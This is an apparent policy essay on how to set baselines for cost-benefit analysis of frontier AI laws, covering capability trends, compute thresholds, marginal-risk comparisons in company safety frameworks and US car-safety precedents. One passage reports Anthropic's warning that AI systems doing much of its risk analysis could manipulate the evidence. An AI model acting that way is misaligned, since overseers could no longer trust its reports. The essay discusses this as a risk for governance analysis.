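The second step is to fit a trend. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 9 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. The previous record was 169, and a five-point gain would take a little over four months at the earlier rate. A week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The jump is less likely to be a fluke now that two companies have reached the same level, but it is still weak evidence of a faster trend. If progress continues at 14 points a year, the best score in November 2028 will be about 202. At 20 points a year it would be 214, which the slower trend would reach about ten months later.

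Time horizons raise the same problem more sharply because they grow exponentially. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the best models at the time had a horizon of around 50 minutes and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It added that progress might have sped up in 2024. Over the 21 months from March 2025 to December 2026, a seven-month doubling time turns 50 minutes into just under seven hours, while a four-month doubling time turns it into about 32 hours, or four working days. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This clearly rules out a static baseline but is too imprecise to choose between the two rates. An analyst should use METR's newest measurements and show the result for more than one starting date.

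The third step, translating capability into expected harm, is the weakest. There is no accepted formula for how many more accidents or attacks follow from ten more points on a capability index. Past incidents help a little, but they are few and involve older models. Controlled trials can show whether people do better at a dangerous task with a model's help. Where neither kind of evidence exists, analysts can use expert elicitation. They also need to consider timing, because some harms become likely only when a cheap or freely downloadable model has the capability, which may be well after the first model has it.

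Finally, the analyst has to account for improvements in defences over the same period. Suppose criminals launch 40 serious AI-assisted attacks this year and defenders stop half, so 20 succeed. Better models double the number of attacks next year. If defenders still stop only half, 40 succeed. If they use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and so stop 70%, 24 succeed. A rule that prevents a quarter of the successful attacks would then prevent six, but an analyst who ignored the better defences would count ten. Software companies and other potential victims would make many of these improvements without any AI law. AI developers' own actions are a separate part of the baseline.

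### What a six-month error does

Suppose a rule costs $100 million over the two years it is in force. Analysts expect models to acquire a dangerous capability at the end of the first year. From then on, misuse does $20 million of damage a month without the rule and $10 million with it.

| Capability arrives after | Months of damage | Damage the rule prevents | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 | $180 million | $80 million |
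| 12 months | 12 | $120 million | $20 million |
| 18 months | 6 | $60 million | −$40 million |

An error of six months in the capability's projected arrival date changes the estimated benefit by half in either direction, and if the capability arrives late, the rule fails the test. The error appears in the projections both with and without the rule, but it does not cancel out, because the rule removes a share of the damage and its benefit therefore grows or shrinks with the damage.

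The same error would matter far less over a ten-year period. The capability would do damage for 108 months in the central case and 114 if it came six months early, a difference of under 6%. But nobody can confidently predict how much damage AI models will do in the tenth year, so using the longer period would replace the timing problem with a worse problem of forecasting damage.

Some harms grow steadily and have no clear starting date. If damage doubles every year, a forecast that is six months behind understates it by 29% in every year of the analysis. If damage doubled every seven months, as time horizons did in the early METR data, the same forecast would understate it by about 45%. This comparison only illustrates how much the growth rate matters, because nobody has shown that damage grows in step with time horizons.

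### A British baseline from before ChatGPT

The UK study by Frontier Economics shows how quickly an AI baseline can become outdated. The government department responsible for digital policy commissioned it to compare regulating AI through one central regulator with regulating it through existing ones. In the baseline, the UK adopted no new AI rules while other countries, starting with the EU, went ahead with theirs.

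The final report is dated March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, but its main data are older. Frontier Economics took its revenue projections from a government report of December 2021, which estimated that British businesses spent £16.7 billion on AI in 2020 and would spend £30 billion in 2025 and up to £82.5 billion in 2040. That implies growth of about 12% a year until 2025 and at most 7% a year after that. The consultancy subtracted 40% of this spending for work that businesses did in-house and 22% of the remainder for imports, and used the result up to 2032 as the value of the domestic market. It started from 1,506 AI firms in 2020 and attributed 28% of future growth to new firms and 72% to more products per firm. It projected venture capital to 2032 by extending the average growth from 2019 to 2021.

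The venture capital projection looks doubtful even without hindsight, since it extends three years of data by more than a decade and 2021 was an exceptional year for technology investment. The larger problem is that the industry's structure changed. The study treats AI as a set of separate products, each with its own compliance costs, as credit-scoring software and image recognition are. That approach fits poorly when thousands of products run on a few general-purpose models, because a rule can then apply to the handful of companies that train those models. The law abroad changed too. The study assumed an EU regime along the lines of early proposals. The version published in 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose models, but the final EU AI Act does.

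Frontier Economics sensibly built its model so that officials could change the assumptions, but updating only the revenue figures would skew the results. The consultancy measured the cost of banning certain products as lost revenue, and it found no way to quantify the benefit of preventing harm, so it described that benefit only in words. Faster growth in the AI market would therefore make the same regulation look more expensive but no more useful, even though there is presumably more harm to prevent in a larger market with more capable models. The consultancy warned readers against relying on the numbers alone.

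### Compute thresholds catch more models every year

Many AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, or "compute", measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26.

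A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time even if nobody amends the law. When experts proposed the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, reaching it cost roughly $100 million (O'Keefe and Frazier 2026, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*). If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, the same training run would cost $25 million in 2028, and many more companies could afford it. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 addressed this by also requiring a training cost of more than $100 million, so that a model could fall outside the law as computing became cheaper.

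In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 operations. They expected the number of new models above these thresholds to grow each year. If the threshold were instead set at one-tenth of the largest training run to date, they expected it to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

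An analyst who holds the number of covered models constant will get both costs and benefits wrong. Suppose compliance costs $2 million per model and a law covers ten new models in its first year and 40 in its fourth. A static baseline would put the fourth-year cost at $20 million instead of $80 million. The benefit probably won't quadruple as well, because most of the additional models will be well behind the frontier by then, and people who want to misuse AI will have better ones available. A fixed threshold that looks efficient when a law passes can therefore look wasteful a few years later.

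Conversely, a dangerous model may stay below the threshold. Frontier AI laws of this kind mostly date from when developers improved models chiefly by enlarging pretraining runs, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned in early 2025 that this approach might be reaching its limits. Companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs, and some researchers blamed a shortage of good text. Developers were turning to "reasoning" models, which improve their answers by doing more computation when someone uses them. Because this computation happens after training, it does not obviously count towards a training threshold.

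Researchers disagreed about whether pretraining had stalled, as the essay acknowledged. A baseline does not need to settle that question. Capabilities have kept rising quickly since then, and training compute alone no longer shows which models are the most capable. Suppose a law covers models above a compute threshold, and these models account for half of the serious risk when the law passes but only a quarter three years later. If the law removes 40% of the risk from these models, it removes 20% of all serious risk at first and 10% later. An analyst who assumed constant coverage would overstate the later benefit by a factor of two.

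Officials can also change what a law covers. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its training compute, and the Act requires it to keep the criteria up to date. The baseline for an amendment to the Act should therefore include the updates officials would probably make anyway. O'Keefe and Frazier also describe proposals to regulate companies according to their total spending on AI research or computing. Such rules would depend less on any single training method, although a fixed spending threshold would still cover more companies as budgets rose.

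### Compliance may become cheaper

Technology changes the cost of a rule as well as its benefits. O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, argue that AI models will do a growing share of compliance work. Models can already attack other models to look for weaknesses, and they could run safety evaluations, watch for incidents and draft legally required reports. If so, applying today's staff costs to the next five years would overestimate the cost of compliance.

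Automation can reduce compliance costs only so far. AI software cannot physically guard a data centre, and some kinds of testing need people by definition. If a law made developers hold back the weights of their most advanced models for six months, the cost of the delay would also remain, however good the software became. O'Keefe and Frazier expect larger remaining costs than does the law professor Paul Ohm, who has written that automation will bring the cost of compliance close to zero.

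An analyst should separate the compliance costs that AI can reduce from the rest before projecting them. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on compliance, of which $6 million goes on work that AI can take over. If the cost of that work halves every year and the rest stays constant, the total falls to $7 million in the second year and $5.5 million in the third. Over three years the company spends $22.5 million, compared with a static estimate of $30 million. Treating the whole cost as automatable would give $17.5 million, which is too low.

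Cheaper testing also changes the baseline, because companies may test more even without a law. A testing rule would then add less cost and less benefit.

O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI has brought the cost of complying with it below a set level. This would protect small companies and reduce the harm done by regulating too early. But the dangerous capability could arrive before the rule takes effect. In the two-year example above, each month of waiting after the capability arrives allows $10 million of damage that the rule would have prevented, so a six-month wait allows $60 million. The wait is worthwhile only if it saves more than that in compliance costs. This seems most likely for paperwork, where waiting does little harm, and least likely for safeguards against severe misuse.

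### When scenarios should replace the trend line

Extending a trend makes sense as long as the process behind it stays roughly the same. The main reason to doubt this for AI is that models may take over AI research, which could make progress much faster than any past trend. Forecasts of when AI could do this research vary widely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

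For now, direct tests give some support to the slower view. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, one achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. These results make it hard to believe that AI R&D is already fully automated. They are weaker evidence about 2028, because the models are changing fast.

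For a rule that officials will review within a year, a trend line with a margin of six months either way is probably good enough. For anything that runs beyond two or three years, an analyst should use scenarios, such as ones where progress slows, continues at the recent rate, or reaches the point where AI automates most AI research. Each scenario should follow the EPA's advice against assuming innovation in only one area, so one with very fast progress in models should also include better defences, cheaper compliance and more models above a fixed compute threshold.

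Scenarios also keep unlikely but important outcomes in view. Suppose a rule runs until the end of 2028 and costs $100 million. If progress follows the trend, it prevents $60 million of damage, and if AI automates AI research before then, it prevents $400 million. The rule breaks even when the chance of the faster scenario is about 12%:

*(100 − 60) ÷ (400 − 60) ≈ 0.12*

An analyst who used Erdil's median of 2040 as the baseline would assume no automation during the period and reject the rule. If the analyst instead used Erdil's 20% as the chance of the faster scenario, the expected benefit would be $128 million, and the rule would pass.

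## Fixed-year and moving comparisons in risk thresholds

An analyst needs more than a good capabilities forecast to predict when a frontier AI law will change anything. Where a law holds companies to their own safety frameworks, the timing also depends on the frameworks' thresholds. Most of these thresholds concern whether a model makes some severe harm easier than it would otherwise be, so the policy itself contains a baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about saying whether that baseline is the tools of a fixed past year or today's tools, including other companies' AI models.

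### How a company's comparison gets into law

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A law that builds on these frameworks also adopts the comparisons the companies chose.

The clearest case is OpenAI's own safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under it, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats, compared with unlimited access to the "tools available in 2021". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, repeats the phrase. OpenAI, rather than any legislator, chose 2021. It could presumably pick a later year when it next revises the document, and the same law would then require safeguards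 for fewer models.

The legal document also contains a comparison with no year. OpenAI puts a model in the lowest weapons tier if it offers "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines". A model that adds little to today's sources but a lot to those of 2021 fits both this tier and the next one up. OpenAI would probably apply the higher tier, but the document contains no such rule.

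Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so the thresholds in its main policy do not automatically become legal duties.

### What the texts say

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) includes a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. A new model that can replace the specialist therefore crosses the threshold even if several models on the market already can.

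Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, made no such comparison and referred only to models that could "significantly help" threat actors. Anthropic still uses that phrase, without specifying a year, in its threshold for known weapons.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures misuse against "a baseline without generative AI". This baseline excludes generative AI but lets everything else change. If laboratory equipment has become cheaper since 2021, Google's baseline includes that change, whereas an evaluator who compares a new model with the tools of 2021 could attribute the equipment's effect to the model. Google's baseline is closer to a true counterfactual but harder to apply, because nobody can observe the present without generative AI, while evaluators can approximate the tools of 2021.

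Google and OpenAI both still take the models now on the market into account when they decide how much protection a dangerous model needs. Google says that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what people can already do. An analyst who reads only the thresholds will therefore expect more safeguards than the companies have promised.

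OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. The requirement to stay more protective would at least stop two companies with the same clause from repeatedly lowering their safeguards below each other's. But it also makes OpenAI's minimum safeguards depend on those of the least careful developer. If that developer blocked 30% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could in principle go from blocking 95% to 35%, as long as it judged that overall risk would barely change.

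Anthropic allows the same kind of argument but makes it harder to use. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers' models pose risks anyway, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, so readers can see the total risk as well as the increment.

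The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, and leave a safety margin. The code's appendices, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors in their description of the weapons risk. They don't specify a date against which to measure this change, so each company can choose its own.

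Elsewhere the code uses moving comparisons. A company need not follow the code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model. But the code does not specify which capabilities count, and a model that is weaker overall might still be better at biology.

The code also lightens some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company need not give outside evaluators free access to the new model after release, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that it need not publish summaries of its framework and model report. The reference must be a model that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025, or one that has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The company must also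 know the reference model in detail, which in practice will usually mean one of its own, so it generally cannot use a careless competitor's model. The new model may not bring materially different risk scenarios or score higher on relevant benchmarks, though the company may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. If the reference model later no longer qualifies, the company has six months to find another or take on the full duties.

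| Text | Comparison in the main misuse thresholds | Where other models come in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021, for known weapons | May lower safeguards, under conditions |
| Anthropic | Best AI models of 2023, for novel weapons only | May justify going ahead, with extra disclosure and approval |
| Google | A world without generative AI | One factor in judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
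| EU code | Not stated | Exemption from security duties; lighter duties for similar models |

### Five models that each add a little

Suppose a novice team has a 2% chance of making a working weapon using the tools available in the fixed year. A framework calls for strong safeguards once a model raises that chance by 10 percentage points. Developers then release five models, each slightly more helpful than the last.

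| Model | Chance of success | Added to the previous best | Added since the fixed year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3 points | 3 points |
| 2 | 8% | 3 points | 6 points |
| 3 | 11% | 3 points | 9 points |
| 4 | 14% | 3 points | 12 points |
| 5 | 17% | 3 points | 15 points |

The fourth model crosses the threshold when compared with the fixed year, although no model comes near it when compared with the tools available just before its release. By the end, the team is more than eight times as likely to succeed as it was at the start.

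The choice of comparison also determines what a law achieves if it requires every developer to follow this framework. Suppose 20 teams try each year and the safeguards work perfectly. Under the fixed comparison, the teams get no help from the fourth and fifth models and must rely on the third, so the expected number of successes is 2.2 a year. Under the moving comparison, no safeguards apply and the expected number is 3.4. With a threshold of 10 points in both cases, the law prevents an expected 1.2 successes a year under the fixed comparison and none under the moving one.

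Whether a model crosses a moving threshold also depends on how often companies release models. If developers had gone straight from the first model to the fifth, the increase would have been 12 points and the fifth model would have crossed the threshold. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to moving thresholds because a company can keep each increase small by releasing models more often while progressing at the same overall pace.

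The EU code might allow a version of this, because it does not make clear whether a model that counted as similarly safe can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, a company could make a series of minor gains and avoid some outside scrutiny each time. The damage would probably be limited, since the company would still have to judge each model against its risk tiers.

### Is marginal risk the right measure?

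The main argument for using marginal risk is that safeguards on one model achieve little if people can get the same help elsewhere, yet still have drawbacks, such as blocking biologists doing legitimate work. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says frameworks are especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, also considers marginal risk a generally sensible measure, and treats comparisons with competitors' models as a newer development.

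Critics reply that every developer can use the argument at once. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* warns that each model may look incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The LessWrong post calls the approach anti-cooperative, because developers should be coordinating to avoid building dangerous models at all. It also estimates that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only roughly three to ten times smaller than the total, and argues that dividing a chance of human extinction by ten is unlikely to make it acceptable.

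That arithmetic leaves out substitution. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models and criminals use them in 30 successful attacks a year. Without any of the models, there would be six. If one company adds perfect safeguards, most of its criminal users switch to the other two, and attacks fall only to 28 a year. If all three companies add them, attacks fall to six.

| Who adds safeguards | Attacks a year | Attacks prevented |
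|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | 0 |
| One company | 28 | 2 |
| All three companies | 6 | 24 |

Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of two attacks. The three reports add up to six attacks, a quarter of what the models cause together. The post therefore underestimates how much of the total risk marginal reporting leaves out when models are close substitutes, which strengthens its main complaint.

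The right comparison depends on whom the policy binds. For one company acting alone, the baseline includes the other two companies' models, and the effect is two attacks. For a law that binds all three companies, the baseline still contains all three models, but the law changes all of them, so the effect is 24 attacks. An analyst who added up the companies' marginal risk figures would badly undervalue the law.

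The argument from marginal risk is much stronger when an equally capable model is free to download, because a new law cannot recall the copies. If criminals in the example could switch to such a model, even safeguards at all three companies might prevent only a few attacks. An analyst should therefore treat a competitor's hosted service, which a law can regulate, differently from a model already on thousands of private computers.

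Fixed-year comparisons stop distinguishing between new frontier models once all of them are well past the threshold. They are still the better trigger for safeguards than moving comparisons, because they count all the danger added since the fixed year. But to estimate what those safeguards achieve, an analyst has to consider what people could use instead of the safeguarded model.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

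A similar choice arises for AI systems that speed up AI research. The pace of progress with AI's help can be compared with either the historical pace or an estimate of how fast progress would be now without that help.

In version 3.4, Anthropic's models cross the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. They also cross it if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automation is a likely cause. For this second test, let *r* be the rate of progress that Anthropic observes or expects. Let *c* be the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and *h* the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. On the most natural reading, the test requires

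*r ≥ 2c and r ≥ 2h*

It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even more. "Double" means two years' worth of overall progress in capabilities in one year. If models normally gained the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing each year, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold increase, which doubling researchers' productivity might not achieve.

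Suppose the fastest past rate was 10 points a year on some capability index. Progress from other sources, such as more computing power and human ideas, has since slowed to 4 points a year, but AI tools raise the total back to 10. Progress is two and a half times as fast as it would be without AI, so it passes the comparison with *c*. But it is no faster than the fastest past rate, so it fails the comparison with *h* and the threshold is not crossed. When AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, the result depends on the observed trend rather than the counterfactual.

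In the July changelog, Anthropic said it would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if AI had made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Its reason is that the slowdown from other causes might keep cancelling out the acceleration from AI, leaving the existing trend unchanged. The threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster pace. Anthropic also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

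This is a reasonable way to detect a runaway process, and the observed trend is easier to measure than progress in a world without AI tools. But the reasoning depends on the slowdown lasting. Suppose new chip factories bring the rate from other sources back up to 10 points a year. If AI still multiplies that rate by two and a half, progress jumps to 25 points a year, well past the threshold of 20. If AI instead adds a fixed 6 points, progress rises only to 16. Anthropic can act on an expected rate as well as an observed one, but to predict the jump it would need an estimate of AI's contribution, which is easy to ignore while the trend is constant.

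Some dangers also depend on how much of the research AI does, whatever the overall pace. Anthropic warns that AI systems at this level might do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. That could happen even if progress is steady. The test for replacing all researchers would cover the extreme case, and Anthropic has another threshold for misaligned systems with access to sensitive assets. But substantial, partial automation could still fall below the research threshold and so not trigger the stricter measures that go with it.

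OpenAI and Google also rely partly on the historical record. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement includes making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. One of Google's thresholds requires progress to accelerate substantially from "historical rates". Neither threshold would be met in the example above. OpenAI's lower threshold probably would be, because it measures AI's contribution even if everything else is slowing down. It applies when a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to the researchers' 2024 baseline.

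A government considering limits on the use of AI in AI research would need the same kind of measure. In the example, a complete ban would cut progress from 10 points a year to 4. An analyst who concluded from the steady trend and uncrossed threshold that AI was contributing little would estimate that the ban would have almost no effect.

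## Voluntary action that might have happened anyway

A law that requires safeguards changes little if companies would have adopted them anyway. Carmakers often install a safety device before the US government requires it, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes US vehicle safety rules, has to estimate how many cars would have had the device without a rule. Three of its rules show how much a rule's estimated effect depends on this figure, and how hard it is to tell whether a carmaker acted on its own or because it expected a rule.

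### Stability control, cameras and automatic braking

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* required it on nearly all new light vehicles by the 2012 model year. Carmakers had already installed it in about 29% of 2006 models and planned to reach 71% by 2011, so the agency used 71% as its baseline.

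NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis FMVSS No. 126 Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007) estimated that raising the share of new cars with the device from the 71% carmakers already planned to 100% would save 1,547 to 2,534 lives a year once every car on the road had it. Compared with a world in which no car had it, the estimate was 5,319 to 9,611. The agency put the cost at $985 million a year, counting only the equipment that carmakers weren't already planning to install. Dividing that cost by the second estimate would understate the cost per life saved by a factor of more than three.

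The 71% rested on better evidence than most forecasts do. Six carmakers, which built about 87% of new light vehicles, had given the agency their confidential production plans. But Congress had ordered the agency in 2005 to issue a rule by April 2009, and the agency asked for the plans in April 2006. NHTSA conceded that the plans might reflect this order. Five days before the agency published its proposal, Ford announced that all its light vehicles would have the device by the 2010 model year. Ford may have been responding to its competitors, to the coming rule or to both.

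The agency also kept the baseline at 71% for every later year, although the share had risen from 10% of 2003 models to 29% of 2006 models and the plans showed it still rising. It acknowledged that one might expect nearly all cars to have such a cost-effective device eventually, but said this might not happen because some of the benefit goes to other road users and buyers may not pay for that. This could explain a lasting gap, but it doesn't show that the gap would stay at 29 percentage points. If carmakers would have reached 90% by 2015 without the rule, the rule's effect on new cars from then on was about a third of the official estimate.

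People who disputed the estimated benefits mostly questioned how well the device worked rather than the baseline. Two associations of carmakers worried that the estimated crash reductions were too optimistic. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that the agency had measured the benefits of more advanced systems than the rule would require. A trade group for makers of car accessories argued for delay because carmakers were already adopting the device voluntarily, ahead of the proposed schedule. The agency made the schedule stricter instead.

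The rear-view camera rule shows how far a baseline can move while an agency is writing a rule. Congress ordered the rule in early 2008 to stop drivers from reversing into people they can't see, especially small children. In its 2010 proposal, NHTSA assumed that 19.8% of new vehicles would have cameras without the rule and put the cost at $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion a year. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) raised that share to 73% for 2018 models and lowered the cost to between $546 million and $620 million. The higher share alone would have reduced the 2010 estimate to roughly $640 million to $910 million. Cheaper cameras probably explain most of the rest of the drop.

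The rule's benefits shrank too. The agency credited it with saving 13 to 15 lives a year, compared with 58 to 69 for cameras on all vehicles.

This time the agency tried to work out how much of the 73% was due to the expected rule. It thought the market accounted for most of it. Navigation systems had already put screens in many cars, which made cameras cheap to add. Honda had made cameras standard on 94% of its vehicles by 2013, some carmakers were adding them before a model's normal redesign, and drivers were buying kits to install themselves. But a carmaker that expects a rule may also add a camera during a redesign, because adding it later costs more. The agency couldn't separate these motives, so it also calculated a lower baseline. It extended the 2008–2012 trend, then assumed the market accounted for half the gap between that trend and 73%. The result was 59%, which implies that the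 older trend alone would have reached about 45%.

| Share of 2018 models with cameras anyway | Yearly cost | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | $546 million to $620 million | $265 million to $396 million |
| 59% | $827 million to $924 million | $398 million to $595 million |

The rule has a net cost in both rows. The choice of baseline could hardly have changed this, because the agency assumed that a camera brings the same benefit on every vehicle, so counting voluntary adoption reduced costs and benefits together. That assumption matters a great deal when the companies that hold out differ from the rest. A camera cost $43 to $45 in a car that already had a suitable screen and $132 to $142 in one that didn't, and the cars still without cameras were presumably less likely to have screens. With AI, the companies that refuse to adopt safeguards voluntarily may be the ones whose models most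 need them. A law that binds only those few companies could then prevent a disproportionate amount of harm.

Carmakers objected that cameras weren't cost-effective and that mirrors would be enough. Public Citizen replied that cameras were the only effective solution. The agency's figures supported the carmakers on cost and Public Citizen on effectiveness. The agency issued the rule because Congress had required one, and because it thought the dollar estimates left out important benefits, such as sparing parents from killing their own child. American Action Forum's *Regulation Review* pointed out that voluntary adoption had lowered the cost to manufacturers.

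Automatic emergency braking stops a car when its sensors detect an imminent collision. In 2016, NHTSA and an insurance industry institute announced that 20 carmakers had pledged to make it standard by September 2022, according to Automotive Dive. NHTSA still issued a rule in 2024 requiring it by September 2029. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Finalizes Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate*, even though the agency's deputy administrator said most new vehicles already had the technology.

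These statements are compatible because the rule requires more than just having automatic brakes. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, describes tests in which cars must react to vehicles ahead at up to 90 miles per hour and to pedestrians at up to 45. The baseline therefore has to be the share of cars that would meet this standard without the rule. An analyst who counted every car with some form of automatic braking would wrongly conclude that the rule would change little. Counting every AI company that does some safety testing would be the same mistake if a law required much better tests.

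No carmaker has to comply with the automatic emergency braking rule yet. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA moved to push the deadline back to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents this as an extension, while Perez calls it a proposal. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) opposes the extra time as an unnecessary delay.

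The baseline for judging the delay is the original rule with its 2029 deadline. The number of extra deaths from the delay depends on how many cars would meet the standard early. In 2024 the deputy administrator expected many to. In 2026 a new administrator, Jonathan Morrison, justified the delay by saying that the technology had not progressed as much as expected. If the earlier forecast is right, the delay will lead to few extra deaths but also save carmakers little money. Both effects will be larger if Morrison is right.

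### Adoption in expectation of a rule

Suppose a carmaker adds cameras in 2012 only because it expects a rule in 2014. If the regulator includes those cameras in the baseline, its analysis won't attribute the lives they save or their cost to the rule. When a regulator announces its intentions years before it acts, much of the rule's effect will be counted in the baseline this way. The finished rule may then appear to have little effect, even if the whole industry changed because it expected the rule.

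The RPC, the British review committee, includes purely voluntary action in the baseline. It counts as regulatory costs any changes that businesses make only under threat of regulation or because the government has announced a policy in advance.

Its example is a legal power that let the government require renewable energy developers to offer local people a stake in their projects. The government meant the power as a backstop to make sure businesses engaged with a voluntary scheme. The department counted what businesses spent on the scheme beyond what they would have spent without the threat. The committee agreed that this was a direct impact of the measure, although the scheme was nominally voluntary.

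This treatment of threats can conflict with the committee's default, which is to hold current practice constant unless there is strong evidence of a change independent of the regulation. If some businesses have already changed their practice because they expect the rule, holding current practice constant includes the effect of the threat in the baseline, which the committee says not to do. To follow both instructions, the analyst has to subtract that effect first. For the American cameras, that would mean starting from the 57% of 2014 models that had them, subtracting the models that got them because of the coming rule, and allowing further growth only with strong evidence that the market would produce it.

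Often nobody can do this subtraction. The committee admits that motives are hard to separate and that isolating the cost due to a threat of regulation may be impractical. Its example is British employers who stopped taking a share of their workers' tips. Customers and the wider public disapproved of the practice, and the government's 2016 call for evidence may have prompted some employers to change. But where the government has said that businesses must act or face a law, the committee says departments should treat the resulting action as an effect of regulation.

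The committee's test is a sensible way to divide responsibility, but it works best when the threat is explicit. An AI company may face a dozen bills, each unlikely to pass, and act because it expects one of them to pass eventually. In that case, no single bill deserves the credit, and the test is little help.

### How much a threat can achieve

Economists have studied how a possible law changes what companies do. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator bargaining with a polluter that may face legislation if they don't agree. A simplified version for safety needs three quantities:

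- *n* is the level of safety the company would choose for its own reasons.
- *s* is the level a law would require.
- *p* is the chance that the law passes if the company does nothing more.

Suppose that going beyond *n* costs the company the square of the extra safety, so each further step costs more than the last. Waiting for the law then has an expected cost of *p*(*s* − *n*)². Volunteering a level *v* has a certain cost of (*v* − *n*)². If volunteering heads off the law completely, the company will agree to any level up to the point where these costs are equal:

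*highest voluntary level = n + √p × (s − n)*

Lawmakers also have a limit. If they care only about average safety, they won't accept less than they would get on average by trying to pass the law:

*lowest acceptable level = n + p × (s − n)*

With *n* at 2, the limits are as follows.

| Chance of a law | Level the law would require | Lowest level lawmakers accept | Highest level the company accepts |
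|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 25% | 10 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 64% | 10 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| 25% | 6 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Even with a 4% chance of a law, the company would go up to a fifth of the way from its preferred level to the legal one, because a small certain improvement costs much less than a large one. A stricter law also makes the threat stronger, as the two rows with a 25% chance show. Where the agreement falls between the two limits depends on who has more bargaining power, which is also an important factor in Segerson and Miceli's model.

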